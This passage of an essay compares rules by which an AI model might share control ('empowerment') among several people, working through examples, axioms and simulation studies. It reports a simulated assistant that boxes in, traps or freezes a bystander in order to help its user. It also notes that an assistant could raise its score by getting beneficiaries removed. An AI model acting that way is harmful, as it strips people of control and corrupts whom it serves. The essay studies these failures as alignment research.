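For the two noisy buttons, goal-attainment power is then log2(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for empowerment. The two results are compatible because the chain puts B, not goal-attainment power itself, below empowerment. In the simulations, average goal-attainment power was 1.228 bits, about twice the average empowerment.

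The proof takes, for each outcome, the highest probability that any action gives it. The sum of these probabilities, Z, is 1.8 for the two buttons, and goal-attainment power is log2 Z. Dividing each of these probabilities by Z gives a reference distribution over outcomes, and no action can make any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is in that distribution. Whichever action is taken, an observer therefore learns at most log2 Z bits about it from the outcome on average, so the capacity can't be higher than that.

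But Heitzig and Potham's conditions require ζ to be greater than 1. For those values, they prove a weaker bound, which uses a version of empowerment reduced by ζ − 1 bits for each bit of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. In the earlier example with four prizes, where each of two buttons gives one of two prizes at random, empowerment is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is also 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the reduced version and goal-attainment power are both 0 bits, so goal-attainment power is now lower than ordinary empowerment.

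Human error can break the bound even when ζ = 1. If a person with the two noisy buttons presses the wrong one 30% of the time, she gets what she wants 66% of the time. Her goal-attainment power is log2 1.32 = 0.40 bits, while her empowerment is still 0.53 bits.

### When a difference in scale is real

Measuring Ben over two hours instead of one doubles his scores, and so does repairing his device. The Nash product gives him 6 switches before and after either change. Because it doesn't depend on the scale of his scores, an arbitrary change in measurement can't alter his share, but neither can a real change in how much he can do with a switch. Maximin reduces his share from 8 switches to 6 in either case, which is sensible if his device has been repaired but a mistake if only the measurement has changed.

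Roberts distinguishes between information that is meaningless and information that is meaningful but unavailable. If comparing Ana's scores with Ben's were meaningless, a rule would have to ignore the comparison. If the comparison is meaningful but the assistant lacks the data, it's better to estimate than to throw away what it knows. Comparisons of empowerment seem to belong mostly in the second category. If Ana and Ben have 3 bits each, each has as much influence as someone choosing among 8 outcomes that are sure to follow from the choice, and the assistant can establish that without comparing their feelings.

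Heitzig and Potham make a similar point about goal-attainment power. A person's chance of reaching a goal always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can be a "utility monster", whose enormous utility outweighs everyone else's interests. But this limits only how much each goal can count, so a person's score can still grow with the number of goals listed. If the assistant's list splits each of Ben's goals into two that are equally easy to attain, his score rises by 1 bit even though his control stays the same. Comparing people's scores therefore requires listing everyone's goals at the same level of detail.

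Once people's scores are comparable, invariance does less to settle which rule to use. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that one might prefer leximin to the sum because leximin requires only comparisons of level, but they think this advantage is illusory if comparisons between people are possible at all. The natural requirement is then that a rule's ranking stay the same when everyone's unit or zero changes in the same way, and both the sum and leximin meet it.

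Empowerment also has a real zero, which allows a wider choice of rules. Roberts shows that without one, a rule that treats scores of 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 8 and 14 must also treat them as exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18, because changing the common unit and zero turns each comparison into the others. Such a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. The Nash product can, because it multiplies amounts measured from zero bits. If two people start with 10 bits each, it allows one to lose 1 bit if the other gains 1.1, but to lose 4 bits only if the other gains 6.7.

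An assistant will often know roughly how one person's scores compare with another's. Roberts describes Sen's idea for such cases, which Sen illustrated with Nero. We can be sure that the emperor gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't compare every gain and loss precisely. Suppose the assistant knows only that Ben's true scores lie somewhere between half and double its estimates. The sum rule gives Ana all 12 switches throughout that range, though at the top end this only ties for best. The product rule gives each of them 6. Maximin gives Ana anything from 3 to 6, so the uncertainty affects maximin a good deal and the other two rules hardly at all.

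Sen ranks one policy above another only if that ranking holds on every plausible scale. Roberts suggests averaging over the plausible scales instead, which always produces a ranking, but one that rests partly on conjecture. An assistant that has to hand out the switches today must choose some division, though it could keep the existing one until it has measured Ben's device more carefully.

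## Can a single formula sit between the sum and maximin?

The sum gives people with little control no priority, and maximin gives them absolute priority. Heitzig and Potham propose a formula with a setting that designers can place anywhere between the two:

P = −log2 Σᵢ 2^(−ξIᵢ)

Here Iᵢ is person i's score in bits, and the setting is the inequality aversion parameter ξ (xi), which can be any number above zero. The assistant prefers policies with a higher P. The formula covers a single moment, and combining moments is a separate step.

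The formula is easiest to read as a total of penalties, where each person adds 2^(−ξI). The minus sign and the logarithm turn a small total into a high P. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for a person with no control, 1/2 for a person with 1 bit, and about 0.001 for a person with 10 bits. Raising someone from 0 bits to 1 therefore lowers the total by 1/2, while raising someone from 9 bits to 10 lowers it by only about 0.001.

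When ξ = 1, a person with k effective options has a penalty of 1/k. Minimising the total penalty maximises the harmonic mean of people's numbers of options. Maximising the sum of bits, as shown earlier, maximises the product of those numbers and so their geometric mean. The harmonic mean depends more heavily on the lowest values than the geometric mean does.

### From one end to the other

When ξ is close to zero, the penalty is nearly a straight line, about 1 − 0.69ξI. Each extra bit then lowers the total penalty by nearly the same amount no matter who gets it, so the formula ranks policies almost as the sum does. When ξ is large, the lowest score largely determines the total. With ξ = 10, a person with 2 bits has a penalty 1,024 times as large as a person with 3. The ranking therefore approaches maximin's, or more exactly leximin's, because when two policies have the same lowest score,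 those penalties cancel out in the comparison and the next-lowest scores determine the ranking.

On a smooth edge of the feasible set, the best point is where

bits Ana loses per bit Ben gains = 2^(ξ(Eₐ − E_b))

The trade-off between two people depends on the ratio of their gains under the Nash product, but on the difference between their scores under this formula. In the example with 12 switches, Ana loses 2 bits for each bit Ben gains, so if switches could be divided, the formula would leave her ahead by 1/ξ bits, or one bit when ξ = 1. With whole switches and ξ = 1, the best division is 5 for Ana and 7 for Ben, which gives them 5 and 3.5 bits. The total penalty is then 0.120, compared with 0.125 for maximin's division and 0.141 for the even split.

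| ξ | Switches (Ana / Ben) | Ana's bits | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 / 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11 / 1 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 7 / 5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 6 / 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 / 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 / 8 | 4 | 4 |

The formula reaches the sum's division at one end and maximin's at the other, and passes through the Nash product's on the way.

As Ben's device gets worse, the formula gives him more switches at first and then fewer. With ξ = 1, he gets 8 switches when each is worth 0.1 bits to him, whereas leximin would give him 10. When each is worth 0.01 bits, he gets only 5, because no number of switches would increase his empowerment much.

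These calculations put channel capacities into a formula that Heitzig and Potham designed for goal-attainment power, and the two measures can differ a lot for someone like Ben. If the two positions of a switch are his only possible goals and he gets the one he wants half the time, the switch has a capacity of 0.5 bits. With the reliability exponent ζ at 2, its goal-attainment power is log2(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. An assistant that used goal-attainment power might therefore divide the switches differently.

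The effect of ξ also depends on the scale of the scores. If designers scored everyone over two hours instead of one, and all the scores doubled, the formula with ξ = 1 would behave as it did before with ξ = 2, and one switch would move from Ana to Ben. A recommended value of ξ therefore means little unless the time horizon is also stated.

### The axioms behind the formula

The formula first appeared in a slightly different form in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. There they chose the shape of the penalty from the functions that economists most often use to express inequality aversion. In the later paper they derive it from axioms, which in plain words are:

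- Individualism and anonymity: P depends only on people's scores, and it doesn't matter who has which.
- Strict monotonicity and continuity: raising anyone's score raises P, and a tiny change in a score changes P only a little.
- Independence: a person whose score is the same under two policies doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change P.
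- Delay invariance: reducing everybody's chances of reaching their goals by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.
- Inequality aversion: this is the strict Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers to the less powerful.
- Limited trade-off: as before, no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for some losses.
- Additivity for one person: if only one person counts, and their situation has two independent parts, P for the whole is the sum of P for the parts.

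Proposition 4 derives the formula from these axioms. The axioms up to and including disempowerment focus imply that P depends on a sum of separate contributions, one from each person. Delay invariance then limits the contributions to three shapes. Reducing everyone's chances by the same factor takes the same number of bits off every score, and only these shapes keep the ranking unchanged whatever that number is. The first is a straight line, which gives the sum of bits. The second is a rising exponential, which favours people who are already powerful; its simplest version gives the sum of people's numbers of options. The third, −2^(−ξI), rises towards zero.

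Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to select this last shape, but neither fairness axiom is needed because disempowerment focus already selects it. If contributions grew without limit, the contribution of a person with unlimited power would outweigh everybody else's, so only the shape with a ceiling can meet disempowerment focus. Anyone who accepts it and the other axioms must therefore accept inequality aversion too, even though disempowerment focus looks at first like a technicality about an imaginary person.

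Under disempowerment focus, adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it. With ξ = 1, one colleague with 3 bits gives a P of 3, while two such colleagues give a P of 2. An assistant that could influence its list of beneficiaries could therefore raise P by getting people removed. The formula is safe only if the list is fixed and people who die or leave stay on it with a score of zero. Heitzig and Potham warn that problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings, but this problem could arise even in a small office.

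### What a defender of each rule would reject

The sum meets delay invariance but fails disempowerment focus, inequality aversion and limited trade-off. A defender of the sum would reject these three requirements, arguing that a bit is worth the same to a person with 20 bits as to a person with 2. That is hard to believe about control, as the discussion of Harsanyi's argument suggested, but it is consistent.

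Maximin fails strict monotonicity, because raising a score that isn't the lowest doesn't change its result. It also fails independence, because when Emil's score is fixed at 1 bit, maximin can rank options equally whatever happens to Clara. A defender of maximin could switch to leximin, which meets both axioms and fails only continuity, but would then have to defend leximin's abrupt changes of choice.

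The product of bits fails delay invariance because, as the previous section showed, subtracting 2 bits from both scores changes how it divides the switches. A defender could answer that the division should change, because a loss of one bit is a larger share of what people have when everyone has less. The product also fails disempowerment focus, because it grows without limit when one score does. It is unusable once scores can be negative, since two people at −1 bit would have the same product as two people at 1 bit.

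A defender of the product who measures gains from a no-assistant baseline has another reply. If a delay lowers the baselines by as much as the scores, the gains stay the same, and so does the option with the highest product. But the ranking then depends on the baselines as well as the scores, so this defender has to reject individualism instead.

Delay invariance also can't restrict the formula under Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals. A goal that already holds has a capability of exactly 1, so no situation can have all its capabilities lower than another's by a common factor, and delay invariance never applies. The proof of Proposition 4 avoids this problem by letting scores be any real number. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper had a weaker requirement, that every course of events fulfil at least one goal. Going back to it looks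 like the natural repair, although scores can then be negative.

### How safe is a person's last bit?

Suppose one person and k others have 1 bit each, so that each can choose between two options. By Corollary 4.1 of Heitzig and Potham, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others can make up for taking that person's only bit. Each of the k + 1 people starts with a penalty of 2^(−ξ), so the total is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with no control has a penalty of 1 and the others' penalties are still above zero, so the total is more than 1.

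With ξ = 1, this protects a person against one other person but not against two. Three people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 2, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, still 1.5. If the other two rise to 3 bits instead, the total falls to 1.25. The assistant would therefore remove one person's only choice so that two others could choose among 8 options instead of 2.

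Protecting one person's last bit against the other 100 people in a firm takes a ξ of about 6.7, and protecting it against 8 billion others takes about 33.

The two earlier cases about Clara show the drawback of settings that high. Her hundred colleagues start with 10 bits each in both cases, while she starts with 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The table shows the lowest scores that each rule allows for whoever loses.

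| Rule | Clara, so that 100 colleagues gain 0.1 bits each | Each of 100 colleagues, so that Clara gains 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 9.9999 |
| Nash product, zero baselines | 3.7 | 9.999 |
| Formula, ξ = 1 | 7.06 | 9.95 |
| Formula, ξ = 7 | 9.24 | 2.58 |
| Formula, ξ = 33 | 9.80 | 1.27 |
| Maximin | 10 | Just above 1 |

With ξ = 1, the formula does well in both cases. Clara keeps about 133 effective options, compared with 13 under the product, and her colleagues give up at most 5 bits in total for her small gain. With a thousand colleagues, she would keep at least 3.9 bits, while under the product she could fall almost to zero. But the formula lets her reach zero once about 15,300 colleagues each gain a tenth of a bit, which the product never does. With ξ = 33, she would keep her last bit even if everyone on Earth stood to gain from her losing it, but Harsanyi's objection applies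 almost in full, because the assistant would take almost nine bits from each of a hundred people to give Clara a hundredth of a bit.

So no value of ξ avoids both problems in large groups. Designers can choose how many people it takes to outweigh one person's last bit, but the higher that number, the more the assistant will take from better-off people for a trivial gain.

### Is this too much aversion to inequality?

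Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how much inequality aversion they imply, citing Corollary 4.1. They believe the idea of minimal individual rights can justify this aversion. On this view, everyone has a claim to some small area of choice that other people's gains can't override.

That defence has two weaknesses. First, with ξ = 1, two people can override the supposed right by gaining enough options of their own. Second, the protection isn't limited to a minimum, because the formula depends only on differences between scores and the corollary therefore holds at every level. If two people have 10 bits each and ξ = 1, the assistant can't take one bit from either of them for any gain to the other, although the loser would still have 512 options. The product would allow it for a gain of just over 1.1 bits. A right to some minimum of choice doesn't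 explain why a person's tenth bit should be as well protected against an equal as their last remaining one. That protection comes from delay invariance, which requires the same trade-offs when everyone's score rises or falls by the same amount.

Smaller trades are easier to accept. Heitzig and Potham calculated in 2025 that when ξ = 1, if a person with 16 options loses one, two more options for another person with 16 will make up for it, as will five more for someone with 32. The formula becomes severe when somebody loses a whole bit, which means half of their options.

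### Splitting a resource between equals

Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to split a resource evenly between equally able people unless returns are strongly convex. It does so in the earlier example, where each person gets 6 books with ξ = 1.

An appendix to their 2025 paper covers cases where the split is unequal. If ξ = 1, there is one unit of the resource to share, and an amount m gives either person f(m) = m² bits, the assistant gives the whole unit to one person. An even split would leave each person with a quarter of a bit, for a total penalty of 1.68, while giving everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with none, for a total penalty of 1.5. Adding a small logarithmic term to f, which makes the first small amounts valuable, changes the split to about 14% and 86%.

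The result also depends on how much of the resource is available. With two units and the same f(m) = m², an even split gives each person 1 bit and a total penalty of 1, which is lower than the 1.06 from giving one person everything. The formula can leave someone with nothing when a resource is scarce and stop doing so when there is more of it. This is defensible if a quarter of a bit is close to useless, but people who rely on the formula to protect the last bit may not expect it.

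Heitzig and Potham also describe a more detailed case. The world has yes-or-no features, each controlled by somebody who will toss a coin unless paid one unit to choose a particular side. A person's goals specify some of these features. The resulting f neither steadily levels off nor steadily steepens, yet they report that an even split is still best, including when the assistant gives more weight to very specific or very general goals. In all these cases the two people are equally good at using the resource, so the results don't apply to Ana and Ben.

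### What anyone has tested

So far, only derivations and toy models support the formula. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham make several predictions without formal analysis, including the claim about splitting resources, and they leave empirical work to a companion paper.

The 2025 paper includes a simulation in a small grid world where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error to maximise the person's long-term power, with ξ = 1 and ζ = 2. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

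This is decent evidence that an assistant can learn useful behaviour from goal-attainment power without guessing a goal. But the grid contained only one person, so at any moment the formula, the sum and maximin would have ranked the possible states in the same order. That limitation was common at the time. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) note in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that earlier work on empowerment-based assistance assumed an agent helping one human in isolation. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large environments, and for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

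## What would an assistant do when people get in each other's way?

In the switch example, Ben lost control only when the assistant gave a switch to Ana, but in the staircase lamp example he could lose it just because she was active too. Suppose Ana and Ben work in adjoining rooms, and each has a heater to turn up or down. Heat leaks through the wall, and draughts change both temperatures at random. Ana's empowerment is the information her heater setting gives about the temperature of her own room. Ben's adjustments reduce that information in the same way as the draughts.

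Information theorists call this an interference channel. The lamp was a single result that both people shared, but here each person has their own. If all the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the capacity is ½ log2(1 + signal/noise), where both quantities are variances, a standard measure of how widely something fluctuates. Suppose each heater can vary its own room's temperature with a variance of up to 10, the draughts add a variance of 1, and a fraction a of each heater's variance reaches the other room. Someone who acts alone then has ½ log2 11 = 1.73 bits. If both act, each has

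½ log2(1 + 10/(1 + 10a))

| Leakage a | Bits each if both act | Total if both act | Total if one acts at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 2.58 | 1.73 |
| 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.73 |

When a is below about 0.33, all three rules let both people act, because an equal division with the largest total also has the largest product and the highest minimum. Above that, the total is larger if only one person acts at a time. Maximin and the Nash product with zero baselines then choose fair turns, which give each person 0.86 bits on average. The sum rule ranks fair turns equally with a policy under which Ben never touches his heater again, since both total 1.73 bits.

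Any difference between the two people breaks that tie. If Ben's heater could produce a variance of only 9, he would have 1.66 bits when acting alone. With a = 1, an assistant following the sum rule would then let Ana act all the time. The product rule would still give each of them half the time, and maximin would let Ben act 51% of the time.

This assumes that a heater's strength has a fixed limit at every moment. If the limit is on average fuel use instead, a person who rests half the time can act with a variance of 20 in the other half. Equal turns then give each person 1.10 bits, for a total of 2.20, while shutting Ben out still gives Ana only 1.73. So if people can save up effort while they wait, the sum rule also leads to equal turns.

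The assistant may be able to do better than any of these divisions by insulating the wall. Cutting the leakage from 1 to 0.1 gives both people 1.29 bits each at the same time, which is an improvement under every rule. An assistant should look for such changes first, since the rules differ only in how they handle the interference that remains.

### When nobody coordinates

With a = 1, Ana is better off using her heater whatever Ben does. Acting gives her 1.73 bits if he rests and 0.47 if he acts, while resting gives her 0. The same is true for Ben, so without coordination they both act and get 0.47 bits each, although taking fair turns would give them almost twice as much.

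Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate outcomes like this for more complicated systems. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how small changes in each agent's actions would alter every agent's later state.
2. Treat an agent's effect on its own state as the signal, and everybody else's effect on that state as noise.
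3. Let each agent spread a limited amount of power over its possible patterns of action, with more power where it gets the most information through the noise.
4. Repeat this for each agent in turn until nobody's choice changes.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, and the heaters are the simplest case. Each person has only one thing to vary, so both use full power and end up with 0.47 bits.

Shah and colleagues then let the agents act on these scores. An "egoistic" agent chooses actions that raise its own empowerment, and an "altruistic" one chooses actions that raise another agent's. In their first experiment, an elastic cord joins the tips of two pendulums, and each agent applies a turning force to its own pendulum. If both agents are egoistic and one is much stronger, the stronger one tends to hold itself upright while the cord restrains the weaker one. If their strengths are similar, both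 can get upright, but each generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent has when strengths are unequal. When the right-hand agent is altruistic, the left-hand one gets upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it couldn't do so by itself.

The second experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents that tend to copy their neighbours' direction. Without further control, they all end up heading the same way, and their average empowerment falls as each loses control over its direction. Egoistic agents keep more control by splitting into two streams that move in opposite directions. In another run with 100 agents, one is the leader and the other 99 try to increase its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rises, and it moves against the rest of the flock, who all head the same way. Shah and colleagues describe this as the group sacrificing its own freedom of direction.

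This is useful for an assistant mainly as a way to calculate the scores. Neither experiment includes an assistant or an agent that maximises a combined score. The flock does show what can happen when everybody serves a single beneficiary, which is the problem a rule for several people has to solve.

The method also looks practical for fairly large groups. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of agents, but an assistant for a large building could probably ignore most pairs of people, because in the flock, agents in the nearest distance band affected each other about 700 times as strongly as those in the next band.

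### How radio engineers share a channel

Communications engineers have worked on the same problem for decades, because nearby transmitters interfere with each other. *Signal Processing and Optimal Resource Allocation for the Interference Channel* (Hong and Luo, 2012) surveys this research. It describes a family of objectives, credited to Mo and Walrand, that runs from the sum of everybody's data rates, through the sum of their logarithms, to the lowest rate. Maximizing the sum of logarithms is called proportional fairness and is equivalent to maximizing the Nash product with zero baselines. Hong and Luo note that moving from the sum of rates toward the lowest rate increases fairness but reduces overall performance.

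They also confirm the pattern in the heater example. It is best for users to transmit at different times or on different frequencies when interference is strong, but they can transmit together when it is weak. For networks with many users, they suggest letting small groups who barely disturb each other share a channel while keeping different groups apart. An assistant could schedule an office the same way, so that only people who really get in each other's way have to take turns.

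*Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2007) applies Nash's bargaining theory directly. Its baseline is the rate each user gets when everyone transmits at full power, because no user would accept less. It then calculates the smallest share of the channel each user needs to match that baseline. If the shares add up to no more than 100%, the users can divide the channel without leaving anyone worse off. In the heater example with a = 1, each person needs 27% of the time to match 0.47 bits, which leaves 46% to divide between them. With a = 0.1, each would need 75%, together more than the whole, so both should keep acting at the same time.

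In one of Leshem and Zehavi's examples, the first user's signal is 100 times as strong as the background noise and the second user's is about 32 times as strong. The first user's receiver picks up 0.4 of the second user's signal strength, and the second user's receiver picks up 0.7 of the first user's. They report that bargaining raises the two users' rates to 1.6 and 4 times the baseline. The same formulas also give the results for the other rules:

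| Rule | Share of the channel | First user's bits | Second user's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | Both use all of it | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| Sum | 76% / 24% | 2.68 | 0.85 |
| Nash product, no-cooperation baseline | 67% / 33% | 2.43 | 1.08 |
| Nash product, zero baselines | 51% / 49% | 1.96 | 1.47 |
| Maximin | 42% / 58% | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Both users gain under every rule, and the total under maximin is only 5% below the largest. The sum doesn't exclude the weaker user because users can concentrate all their power in their own share of the channel, like the people who save fuel. Under the product, the first user starts from a higher no-cooperation baseline, partly because that user drowns out the second.

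The rules also differ in how hard it is to find the best policy. Hong and Luo summarise results by Luo and Zhang and by later researchers. With a single channel and many users, maximising the sum is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case, but efficient methods exist for maximin and for the product with zero baselines. With two or more channels, all three problems are NP-hard.

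Much of the difficulty comes from deciding who should act at the same time. Leshem and Zehavi show that if only one user may use each frequency at a time, standard methods can find the Nash solution efficiently. They also prove that N users need to take turns on at most N(N − 1)/2 frequencies, provided no two frequencies suit a pair of users in exactly the same proportion. Each remaining frequency goes to a single user. By the same reasoning, two people who share 50 pieces of equipment would need to take turns on at most one.

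According to one result in this field, interference doesn't reduce capacity if it is strong enough, which seems to contradict the heater example. The receiver can first work out the other user's message, which is louder than the intended one, and then subtract it. With the heaters, this would require Ben's heater to affect Ana's room at least 11 times as strongly as her own does.

An observer who can subtract Ben's effect can tell exactly what Ana did, so her score is 1.73 bits, but her room is still too hot. She can get the temperature she wants only if she learns Ben's setting in time to allow for it. For people making ordinary adjustments, treating the interference as noise gives a more realistic score.

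### Experiments with an assistant

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about what an assistant does to somebody in its user's way. They simulate a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk towards a goal. When either reaches it, they earn a point and a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping with that.

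Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
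| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the differences between the objectives could easily be due to chance, but in the last two they are much too large for that, although the layouts were the same. So the harm depends on the assistant's objective as well as on the space, and a more capable assistant isn't necessarily more harmful.

In the layouts where the bystander lost most, the way the assistant caused harm depended on what it could do. An assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap out of them and stood in it. One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. One that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander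 tried to move near the user.

Freezing the bystander is like switching off Ben's heater so that Ana's adjustments have more effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. They think the assistant that maximises empowerment has less reason to do this because it always assumes that the bystander is moving at random when it estimates the user's future options. If that explanation is right, the low rate of 27% is partly due to how the assistant estimates empowerment. An assistant with more accurate estimates might detect that the user has more control while the bystander is frozen, which would give it a reason to freeze the bystander.

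Their estimates are cruder than their definition of effective empowerment in another way. The published procedure fixes a person's first action, then moves everybody, including the assistant, at random for the remaining steps. It measures how much an observer can learn from that first action about the person's position three steps later. It can therefore detect a badly placed box, but it can't fully detect an assistant that keeps interfering on purpose.

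The layouts aren't a neutral sample of shared spaces either. The program that generates the layouts starts the user where boxes can trap them and places the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. This gives the assistant a way to help the user and usually leaves the bystander with something to lose. The percentages are good evidence that this kind of harm arises easily, but they don't measure how common it would be in real offices.

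### What happened when the assistant added the scores

In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Across all 106, the user earned fewer points and the bystander earned more.

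This is encouraging for the sum rule, which helped the bystander about half the time even in its simplest form. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues illustrate, both people had more empowerment and earned more points than with a random assistant, though the user had less of both than with an assistant of their own. The remaining 48% are harder to interpret. The assistant may have been unable to help, or it may have held back because helping would have reduced the user's empowerment by more bits than it increased the bystander's. Maximin or the product might have changed the result in the second case but not in the first.

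The test also leaves out the conditions under which the sum does worst. It had only one bystander, so small gains to many people couldn't outweigh one person's loss. The estimates covered only three steps ahead. The user and the bystander followed fixed path-planning rules, and neither learned to avoid the assistant or take advantage of it. Yang and colleagues add that choosing the weights is difficult because no answer about whom to favour is right, and that with many bystanders the assistant might not know what each can do.

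They credit the idea of adding people's empowerment to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. That paper uses a slightly different measure, "joint empowerment", which is the capacity from everybody's combined actions to the next state of the world, as if the group were a single agent. This avoids the double counting that came from adding Ana's and Ben's separate scores for the staircase lamp. But the lamp's joint figure is 1 bit even if Ana has the only working switch, so joint empowerment reflects who holds control even less than the sum does.

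Van der Heiden and colleagues added joint empowerment to the reward of agents that already shared a goal. In a task where three agents had to reach three different landmarks, the collision rate fell from 53% with the standard training method to 13%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 96%. In a driving simulation with junctions, the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 5.6%, and cars gave way to each other more readily. Maximising a group's total control can therefore reduce obstruction. But these agents shared a reward, so no car gained by going first at another's expense.

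Earlier work also added separate scores. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) control a computer-game opponent with a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and its influence over what the player perceives. The usual weights are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, so the opponent tries to reduce the player's options. Their previous work gave the player's empowerment a positive weight to create a helpful companion.

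None of these experiments compares the sum, maximin and the Nash product on empowerment. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner's 2025 abstract mentions tests of "multi-agent extensions of empowerment" that let an assistant help one person without harming another, but it gives no formulas or results. A direct comparison would take little computing time. Training one assistant in one grid layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so training one under each rule in all 110 layouts would take roughly 17 hours.

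In the meantime, we can predict what the assistant would do in some cases. If it is standing on the bystander's goal and another spot is just as good for the user, the sum, the product and leximin all require it to move. If the bystander is trapped with 0 bits of empowerment, maximin and the product with zero baselines both require the assistant to free them whenever it can do so without leaving the user at 0 bits. The sum requires this only if the bystander gains more bits than the user loses.

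Freezing a bystander should separate the rules most clearly. Suppose the bystander has 1.5 bits, and freezing them would give every user nearby another 0.2 bits. An assistant following the sum rule wouldn't do it for one user, but it would for eight. An assistant following maximin or the Nash product wouldn't do it for any number of users, provided that everyone had some control to begin with and that the assistant scores each moment separately.

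### How people might exploit each rule

People who know how an assistant divides control will sometimes try to get a larger share. The simulated people in these experiments never do this, so what follows is inference from the rules. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent's estimate of empowerment depends on the quality of its model of the world. Anyone who can mislead the assistant about the world can therefore change its estimate of their own empowerment.

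Maximin rewards people for appearing less powerful than they are. In the example with 12 switches, it gives Ana 4 and Ben 8 because Ben's device fails half the time. If Ana persuades the assistant that her device is just as bad, she gets 6 switches, all of which work perfectly. If she persuades it that hers fails three times in four, she gets 8. Breaking her device to match Ben's wouldn't help, since 6 switches at half a bit each would give her 3 bits instead of the 4 she started with. If Ben pretends as well, the assistant may have no reliable information about either of them.

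Under the sum rule, people benefit from appearing effective. If Ben convinces the assistant that each of his switches is worth 1.1 bits, he gets all 12. He could also connect his switches to extra lights that nobody needs, so that each setting seems to have more distinguishable results.

The product with zero baselines is harder to manipulate in this way because it ignores the scale of each person's scores. But it rewards people for hiding control they already have. If Ben hides his three switches at home, he gets 6 of the 12 shared switches instead of 3. Under maximin, hiding them gets him 8 instead of 6.

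When people interfere with each other, one of them can also refuse to take turns to get more control. Suppose a = 1 and the assistant can switch off Ana's heater but not Ben's, and Ben leaves his on all the time. Under the sum rule, the total is 0.93 bits if Ana also acts and 1.73 if she doesn't, so the assistant keeps her heater off and Ben gets his way completely. Maximin lets Ana act all the time, which leaves each of them with 0.47 bits, less than the 0.86 Ben would have had from fair turns. The product lets Ana act 68% of the time, which leaves Ben with exactly the 0.86 bits he would have had from fair turns but reduces Ana to 0.32.

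The product loses this advantage if its baseline is what people get when everyone acts at full power, as in Leshem and Zehavi's model. If Ben installed a heater that could produce twice the variance, his baseline would rise from 0.47 to 0.75 bits and Ana's would fall to 0.28. Even if he then agreed to take turns, the product would give him 59% of the time instead of half.

Effective empowerment makes deception even easier, because someone who always books the same room scores 0 bits. Under maximin, a colleague could get priority just by sticking to a routine whenever the assistant is measuring. Empowerment itself is safer in this respect because it ignores people's habits.

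## Should the rule apply to each moment, to whole lives or to chances?

When Ana's and Ben's heaters interfered badly, maximin and the Nash product favoured fair turns because the assistant averaged each person's empowerment over time before applying the rule. If it instead applies either rule at each moment and then averages the results, that rule no longer favours taking turns.

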